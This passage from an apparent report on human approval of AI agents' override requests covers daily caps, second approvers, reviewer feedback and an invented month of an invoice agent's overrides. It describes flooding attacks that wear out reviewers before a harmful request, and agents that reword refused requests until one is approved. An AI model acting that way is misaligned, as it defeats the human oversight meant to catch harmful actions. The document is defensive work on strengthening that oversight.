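A cap limits how many overrides one approver may decide in a day. EU rules similarly limit baggage screening officers to inspecting X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

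A cap also helps against flooding, in which an attacker wears out the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer would send 44 of an attacker's 50 filler requests, 19 more than the reviewer can handle. The harmful request then had a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attacker had no success until the filler reached about 100 requests.

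A cap causes delays because once supervisors reach it, the remaining requests have to wait or go to someone else. If the system approved those requests automatically, an attacker would only need to use up the cap to get a release through unexamined. Employees may also bundle ten releases into one request to stay under the cap.

Refusals can also add to the approver's load. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are built to look for another route after a refusal. One person they interviewed had refused several requests and could no longer tell whether the agent's new approach respected the limit. Each reworded request gives a tired approver another chance to give in, so the screen should show earlier refusals next to the new request.

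Expiry dates stop old permissions from piling up. AWS recommends either requiring fresh confirmation of higher-risk standing permissions at set intervals or not allowing them at all. But someone renewing a permission may be tempted to copy the old reason if it is in front of them. The renewal form could leave the reason blank and show what the permission has allowed since the last renewal. Federal agencies kept systems running on expired authorizations because switching them off would have stopped work. When an agent's permission expires, the agent can instead ask a person each time, which is inconvenient but lets work continue.

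### Second approvers and feedback

Salerno and colleagues suggest stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. A second approver could provide the confirmation. If two approvers each catch 60% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. In practice, they tend to make the same mistakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which pairing searchers did not help them find rare targets, and Chen and Howe note that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

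The two approvers should therefore check different evidence. One could phone the supplier while the other compares the invoice with the purchase order. This roughly doubles the work, so it only makes sense for large or irreversible payments. It also fails if each assumes the other has done the real check.

The evidence on giving approvers feedback is mixed. In one baggage simulation that Chen and Howe describe, the experimenters inserted short bursts in which half of the images contained a target and told participants whether they had been right. Participants missed fewer rare targets between the bursts but raised more false alarms. In other studies, the effect wore off within a few dozen images.

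Results from the workplace are weaker. In the trial that Ho and colleagues analyzed, most groups of employees saw a training page as soon as they clicked on a fake phishing link, while a control group saw only an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later fake, but they may have been more careful to begin with. One specific sentence on the approval screen, such as "The contract has a different account number", would probably help supervisors more than a training page that they close at once.

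### Turning repeated overrides into policy

When supervisors keep approving the same override, the office can replace it with a rule. The procedure might be as follows:

1. Software groups overrides in the log that have the same kind of data, destination and reason.
2. After, say, six approvals in a group, an auditor checks whether the reasons were true.
3. Someone other than the usual approver writes a narrow rule with a named recipient, a fixed format and an expiry date.
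4. The office runs the rule on past requests, including refused ones and seeded tests, to see what it would have allowed.
5. The auditor keeps sampling what the rule lets through.

The check in step 2 prevents six careless approvals from becoming a permanent permission. An attacker might deliberately create such a pattern by sending several harmless requests before the harmful one. PerMIT does not audit its pooled confirmations at this point, so Jiang and colleagues' guarantee depends heavily on the reviewers' catch rate.

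AWS advises limiting each standing permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. Software can also ignore rules that are too broad, as Claude Code's auto mode does with rules that would allow any Python program.

In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18.0. After counting the time they spent on the rules, they saved about 13 seconds in total, which could be chance. Their firm rules ("allow" and "never") blocked 31 of the 46 unrequested actions they covered (67%), whereas participants refused only 33% of the unrequested actions they had to decide on during the task. The comparison is rough, because participants chose which categories to have firm rules for. They also had no record of past overrides to learn from when they wrote the rules.

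A rule can fail if the software misclassifies a tool. Yan also built a model-based classifier to sort tools into categories. In a simulation, "never" rules that relied on it let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

### A month of the invoice agent's overrides

In this invented example, three supervisors handled 200 real override requests from the finance office's agents in one month. Of these, 150 were to endorse payment details, including 20 new account numbers, and 50 were to release ledger data. An auditor added ten seeded tests, five with false account numbers and five with releases that contained a competitor's rates.

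| Figure | This month | Usual | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests approved | 196 of 200 | 97% to 99% | none |
| Seeded tests refused | 6 of 10 | 27 of 30 last quarter | find out which ones supervisors missed |
| Mistakes found in blind re-review | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | none |
| New accounts with a matching phone call | 18 of 20 | all | phone the other two suppliers today |
| Median time to approve a release of about 500 words | 20 seconds | 95 seconds | re-read this month's releases |
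| Releases with the same reason | 31 of 50 | 12 of 50 | check the reason, then consider a rule |
| Most overrides by one supervisor in a day | 38 | 14 | introduce a cap |
| Refused requests that the agent reworded and got approved | 2 of 4 | 0 | re-examine both |

The approval rate is normal, but the seeded test results are not. If the supervisors still had a catch rate of 90%, they would refuse six or fewer of the ten tests in only about 1% of months. The office should choose this threshold in advance, because someone who checks eight measures every month will eventually find one that looks odd. A good month is weaker evidence, because supervisors whose catch rate had fallen to 60% would still refuse seven or more tests in about 38% of months.

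The supervisors refused all five false account numbers but only one of the five bad releases. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so a median review time of 20 seconds suggests that they have stopped reading the releases. The contractors who received the releases are unlikely to complain, so someone should read every release from that month, not just a sample. The supervisors should approve no more until that is done.

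The two missing phone calls can be investigated without statistics. According to both records, a supervisor called the supplier, but the phone system shows no such call. The supervisor may have used a mobile phone, but only a call to each supplier will show whether the money went to the right account.

The re-review is only weakly reassuring, because finding no mistakes in 20 approvals is compatible with a true mistake rate of up to 14%, or about 27 of the 196.

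Of the 31 releases with the same reason, 24 sent weekly project totals to the same six contractors. If the auditor finds that those 24 contained only totals, a rule can handle such releases instead, which would cut the number that supervisors have to read by almost half. The 38 overrides in one day came on the last working day of the month, as did three of the four missed tests. The office could cap each supervisor at 15 overrides a day and send the rest to a colleague. Next month's tests should include more bad releases, because five are too few to show whether these changes have worked.
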